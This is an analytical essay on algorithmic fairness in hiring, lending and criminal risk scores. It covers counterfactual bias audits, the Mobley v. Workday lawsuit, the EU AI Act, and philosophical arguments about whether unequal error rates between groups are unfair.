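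Suppose another filter marks women down for their names, but qualified women have stronger CVs than qualified men. It refuses 20 of 100 qualified people of each sex, so there is no gap in false-negative rates. If the women's CVs had carried men's names, the filter would have refused only 10 of them. A paired test would show that the other 10 women lost their interviews because of their names.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) extends the paired test to real records. The method replaces a person's protected traits, and other features that stand in for them, with those of the favoured group, then checks whether the decision changes. In a test on census income data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed by those traits, compared with 6% when decisions were chosen by group membership.

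This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose decision changes under the same replacement. The test also used no hiring data. More fundamentally, the auditor has to decide which features are stand-ins for a protected trait and which are legitimate qualifications. In the career-gap example, the method would find widespread harm to women if the auditor treated a gap as a stand-in for sex, and none if the auditor treated it as a sign of experience.

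### Mobley v. Workday

False negatives do more harm when many employers use the same filter. If five employers each reject 20% of qualified applicants independently, all five will reject about one qualified person in 3,000. If they use the same filter in the same way and each applicant sends them all the same CV, they will all reject the same 20%.

This is partly why the US lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* matters, since Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Job applicants sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the case is the first proposed class action to broadly target this kind of software.

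In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the applicants' recent additions to the case to proceed. One is a claim that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history. A test that changed only names would not detect such rejections. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

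More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim since the judge provisionally allowed it to proceed as a group action in May 2025. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to end the group action and refuse to allow wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday contends that there is no evidence that its AI features assessed most of the 15,000. It also points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

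Workday also argues that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This shows little, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever software the employer used. The missing ages are a more serious obstacle, because without them nobody can calculate selection rates by age, let alone false-negative rates. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

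### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than New York's law to requiring error rates. It classes AI recruitment systems as high-risk, so developers must document each system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom employers are meant to use it. But the act doesn't require developers to report recall, and it sets no maximum gap between groups, so a developer could report similar overall accuracy for two groups with very different false-negative rates.

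These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 for recruitment systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

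## Is an unequal error rate unfair in itself?

Philosophers disagree about whether a large gap in error rates between groups is a wrong in itself, or even good evidence of one. A law that set a maximum gap would treat it as at least good evidence of a wrong. The EU's AI Act sets no maximum. Suppose an auditor finds that a lender refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 30% in group B. The sample is large and the repayment records are complete and correct, so the gap is real, but the lender may or may not have treated anyone unfairly.

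### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses an imaginary case to argue that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. Everyone in a population gets a coin at random, and each coin has a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. The people then go into room A or room B, also at random. A program uses each person's label as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%.

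Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins. Room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are as follows, with heads as the positive class:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
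| Predicted tails, landed tails | 7 | 6 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Average score of those who landed heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The base rates are equal in the two rooms, so they can't explain the gaps. The program makes more mistakes in room B because each coin there has a close to 50% chance of landing heads. Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and the program violates ten of them. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because in each room, among people with the same score, the share whose coins land heads matches that score.

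Yet the program seems perfectly fair. It uses only the labels, not the rooms, and no other method would be expected to make fewer mistakes. A single fair program that violates a criterion shows that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. If Hedden is right about this program, a gap in error rates can't be unfair in itself.

The argument doesn't depend on people getting their characteristics by a fair process. Suppose a calibrated model predicts default from people's real incomes and debts, some of which reflect past discrimination. If someone sends these people into two rooms at random, the model's error rates may differ between the rooms. The past discrimination was unjust, but the model is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

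### Are people like coins?

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden written with three colleagues. As Fleisher explains in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, the reply's main point is that the label on a coin in Hedden's example gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a lender predicts what one person will do from what other people did. On this view, criteria such as equal error rates apply only when a prediction about one person relies on other people's data.

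Fleisher answers by changing the example. The coins now come from factory runs, every coin in a run has the same chance of landing heads, and someone labels each coin based on how earlier coins from its run landed. Society also uses the predictions to hand out scarce goods that it has decided to distribute by lottery. The predictions now rely on other coins and have serious consequences. The error rates still differ between the rooms, and still nobody seems to have a complaint.

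This meets the objection as stated, but an important difference is that all the coins in a run have the same chance, so the label leaves nothing out, while applicants with the same credit score can differ greatly. The lender could often have found out more about them. A creditworthy applicant with a thin credit file can therefore complain, as nobody with a labelled coin could, that the lender judged her on too little information.

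Hedden accepts that the coin example is unrealistic. Race and sex, unlike rooms, affect people's characteristics and have been grounds for oppression. Real groups with equal base rates also probably have fairly similar risk distributions, so a gap as large as the one between the rooms would need explaining. Hedden allows that such a gap can be evidence of unfairness, for example because the model may be relying on stand-ins for group membership. The example therefore shows that a gap can occur without unfairness, but not that this is usually the case for real groups.

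Calibration may not be necessary for fairness either. Fleisher imagines a city that gives every house the maximum score for lead paint and recommends removing the paint from all of them. Black homeowners' houses are more likely to contain lead, so the same score means a higher risk for them than for other homeowners. Nobody can reasonably complain, because removing the paint is a small burden compared with the harm of poisoning a child. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, also argues that people don't ordinarily think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfairly biased. But the lead example works because every household gets the same helpful decision. When a lender refuses some applicants, a score that understates one group's chance of repaying holds that group to a stricter standard.

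Hedden's conclusion is mainly about predictions, and a fair prediction can still lead to an unfair decision. Hedden compares this to charging drivers to enter a congested city, which takes a larger share of poorer drivers' incomes. The best response may be to keep the charge and cut poorer people's income tax. Similarly, a government might keep a fair model and reduce disadvantage in other ways. Hedden admits that this may be politically impossible and that a company selling a model can't change tax law, and thinks that in some such cases there is good reason to change or abandon even a fair model. An auditor who accepts the whole argument could still recommend changing how a lender uses its scores.

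### Would anyone rather be in the other group?

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false-positive rates do not measure fairness. In Long's example, the same rule applies to two sections of a class, but the false-positive rate is 10% in one and 40% in the other.

Unequal error rates are easy to produce. Suppose a teacher with two sections of 100 students warns every student with a poor homework record that they are likely to fail. In both sections, 60% of these students do fail, compared with 10% of the others. The first section has 20 students with poor records and the second has 60. The teacher therefore wrongly warns 8 of the 80 students who pass in the first section (10%) and 24 of the 60 who pass in the second (40%). "Positive" here means likely to fail, so these false positives correspond to false negatives in lending.

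Long argues that a student has no reason to prefer the section with the lower error rate. Both sections would warn students with poor records and no one else, so changing sections would change a student's classmates but not whether the student got a warning.

This is convincing for sections of a class, because students can move without changing their homework. It is less convincing for race, because a person born into another racial group might have had a different income, school and credit file. Someone who knew only that they would be creditworthy would sensibly prefer a group in which lenders refuse 10% of creditworthy people to one in which they refuse 30%. But the reason may be the second group's worse circumstances rather than the lender's rule, so this preference alone doesn't show that the lender is at fault.

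### Belief and action

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes a middle position. Calibration and precision are relevant to what a decision-maker should believe about a person with a given score. Hellman thinks fairness is usually about how to act, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should vote to acquit John in a criminal trial, but should find him liable if Bill sues. The juror's belief is the same in both cases, but wrongly convicting someone of a crime is a much worse mistake than wrongly finding them liable.

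Using the criminal standard of proof for white defendants and the civil standard for Black ones would clearly be unfair. Hellman looks for that kind of double standard by comparing the ratio of the false-positive rate to the false-negative rate in each group. In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, where "positive" means reoffending, this ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). It looks as though someone had decided that wrongly rating a person as dangerous mattered less if the person was Black.

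Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio also depends on how much evidence of risk there is about each group's members. In Hedden's rooms, the ratios are 3 and 1 even though the program uses the same 50% cut-off for everyone. Unequal ratios are therefore a reason to suspect unfairness, but not proof of it.

One reason for suspicion is that the data may be wrong. A second, which Hellman calls compounding injustice, applies even when the data are right. Hellman's example is a parole board that is less willing to release prisoners who were abused as children, because they are more likely to reoffend. The prediction may be accurate, but the board is using an injustice done to the prisoner as a reason to treat him worse. A lender might do the same if members of group B have little credit history because banks used to refuse them.

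The ratio of false positive to false negative rates can miss large differences between groups. If both error rates are 10% in one group and 40% in another, the ratio is 1 in each, although the second group suffers both kinds of error at four times the rate. Belief and action are also not entirely separate. For example, COMPAS overstated women's risk in Broward County, so a court that accepted their scores as accurate would have treated them unfairly.

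Fleisher extends the idea of evidence to every statistical criterion, including calibration. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, even though a murderer can wear gloves and a stolen knife may have its innocent owner's prints on it. A gap in error rates can likewise be evidence of unfairness without being necessary or sufficient for it. The strength of that evidence depends on what else the auditor knows. If base rates differ and a fair score for that purpose should be calibrated, the auditor should expect some gap in error rates, so finding one is only weak evidence of unfairness.

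In the COMPAS case, Fleisher suggests that the gap in false-positive rates may outweigh the evidence from calibration, because jailing people unnecessarily is such a serious harm. But the seriousness of a harm doesn't make it more likely that the gap came from unfair treatment. It is a better reason to investigate the gap thoroughly than to trust it as evidence. Fleisher argues more convincingly that the difference in rearrest rates is the result of past and perhaps continuing injustice, so the gap is evidence about the justice system as a whole, even if the score is accurate.

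### What separate cut-offs cost

One way to remove a gap in error rates is to use different cut-offs for different groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this often makes things worse, and that decision-makers should usually apply the same cut-off to the best available estimate of each person's risk.

Their argument starts from costs and benefits. Detaining a defendant has a cost, and it prevents a crime only if that defendant would have committed one. Detention is therefore worthwhile when:

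risk of a crime > cost of detention / benefit of preventing a crime

If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cut-off is 1/4, or 25%. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model of violent crime in Broward County, this cut-off produces a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants. The least costly way to equalise the rates is to raise the cut-off to 31% for Black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round. That must be a slip, because a 17% cut-off for Black defendants would widen the gap, and the paper goes on to describe the white cut-off as too strict.)

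Both changes do harm if 25% is the right cut-off. Detaining 100 white defendants with a 20% risk prevents 20 crimes, which are only as bad as 80 detentions. Releasing 100 Black defendants with a 30% risk avoids 100 detentions but allows 30 crimes, which are as bad as 120 detentions. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that Black communities would suffer much of the harm from those crimes, since most victims of violent crime know their attacker. Equal error rates would therefore leave both groups worse off.

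This conclusion treats a group's welfare as a single total. The Black defendants the court releases would benefit, but the victims of the additional crimes would be harmed. Someone who thinks a court owes more to the people it jails than to people others might harm would not simply add these gains and losses together.

The argument also assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever it affects. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that this may be false, because detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one. By their formula, cut-offs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants would be right if detaining a Black defendant did about 1.8 times as much harm and the benefit of preventing a crime were the same. Unequal harms can therefore justify different cut-offs, but they don't show that error rates should be equal, because it would be a coincidence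 if the true harms were the ones that equalised those rates.

The same reasoning applies to loans. Suppose a default does four times as much harm as a repaid loan does good. The best cut-off is then an 80% chance of repayment. If a repaid loan does twice as much good for people who can't borrow elsewhere, the best cut-off for them is 4/6, or 67%. A lender could apply that lower cut-off to anyone without another source of credit, whatever their race. Because the difference in benefit depends on access to credit, this would fit it better than a separate cut-off for each race, which US law forbids.

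Lenders usually set their cut-off where they break even. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the interests of decision-makers, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. A single cut-off may treat applicants alike by the lender's standard and still be far from the cut-off that would benefit them most. Kasy recommends studying how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. Equal error rates would be a poor substitute for that, because they don't measure how much each mistake harms the person it affects.

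### Different penalties for people who behaved alike

Chouldechova makes a case for taking error rates seriously that doesn't depend on what caused the gap. As in the COMPAS dispute, when a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, unequal false-positive rates mean unequal average penalties for people who did not reoffend. A similar formula covers people who did:

difference in average penalty among reoffenders = added penalty × difference in false-negative rates

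If the added penalty were 12 months, Black reoffenders would serve about 2.4 months more on average than white reoffenders, based on ProPublica's figures. The difference would be similar among people who did not reoffend.

Chouldechova also simulated sentences for the Broward County defendants using ranges based on Pennsylvania's guidelines. Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants facing charges of the same severity, both among those who reoffended and those who did not. The most serious category had too few cases to tell. The pattern was similar when sentences rose gradually with the score instead of jumping at a cut-off.

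The formula also applies to benefits. If a loan is worth $3,000 to a creditworthy applicant, and the false-negative rate is 10% in group A and 30% in group B, creditworthy members of group B are $600 worse off on average than those of group A.

A defender of the single cut-off can reply that these people behaved alike only afterwards. When the court or lender made its decision, it couldn't know who would reoffend or repay, and it treated people with the same estimated risk the same way. This is a good defence against a charge of discrimination, but it doesn't show that the burden of mistakes is fairly shared. A government that chooses the route of a new road fairly may still owe something to the people whose homes it demolishes. Similarly, a lender with a fair cut-off might still owe refused applicants a second review or a chance to supply more evidence.

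Whether a mistake is a burden depends on its consequences. Fleisher describes an example from the philosopher Castro in which a court offers free anger-management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. The false-positive rate is higher for men, but the men whom the court wrongly labels as high-risk receive free help. Long also points out that requiring equal false-positive rates has perverse results when a positive label brings a benefit. This objection doesn't apply to false-negative rates in lending and hiring, because a qualified person who is refused misses out on a loan or a job.

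Chouldechova suggests that, in some cases, it may be best to give up equal precision to balance the error rates. For COMPAS to match white defendants on both precision and the false-positive rate, it would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with the 28% it did miss. Letting precision differ even slightly allows many more ways to balance the error rates. One is to use a separate cut-off for each group, although this brings back the drawbacks that Corbett-Davies and Goel describe.

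### Levelling down

A decision-maker can also equalise error rates by making more mistakes about the group it serves better. Suppose the lender that refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 30% in group B has two options:

| | False-negative rate, group A | False-negative rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Refuse more good applicants from group A | 30% | 30% | 0 |
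| Collect better information about group B | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

The first option closes the gap without helping anyone in group B. The second halves group B's false-negative rate without harming group A, but it leaves a gap. An auditor who looked only at the gap would choose the first. Philosophers call the first option levelling down and have long raised it as an objection to theories that value equality for its own sake.

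Fleisher gives a similar example using COMPAS. The developer could equalise false-positive rates by raising white defendants' scores. In ProPublica's data, this would wrongly rate about 320 more white defendants as higher risk, without changing any Black defendant's score. Making a model less accurate for one group can also equalise the rates. Equalising both false-positive and false-negative rates may require changing some of a classifier's predictions at random, which *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* (2025) calls "intuitively disturbing".

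Long treats such cases as a reason to doubt that equal false-positive rates matter. Fleisher replies that the cases show only that some ways of removing a gap are bad. If a gap is evidence of unfairness, raising white defendants' scores removes the evidence but not the unfairness. Fleisher's reply is more convincing, because a smoke alarm can be useful even though removing its battery doesn't put out the fire. But the reply also means that developers who train a model to have equal error rates can't cite those rates as evidence that the model is fair.

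Levelling down is less likely in hiring when the number of interviews is fixed. An employer that rejects more qualified people from group A has interviews to give to someone else. If those interviews go to qualified members of group B, one group gains what the other loses, and the employer is choosing how to share the interviews. A lender has no fixed number of loans to give, so it can refuse more people from group A without approving anyone else. An auditor can detect levelling down by comparing each group's error rates before and after the change, instead of looking only at the gap between them.
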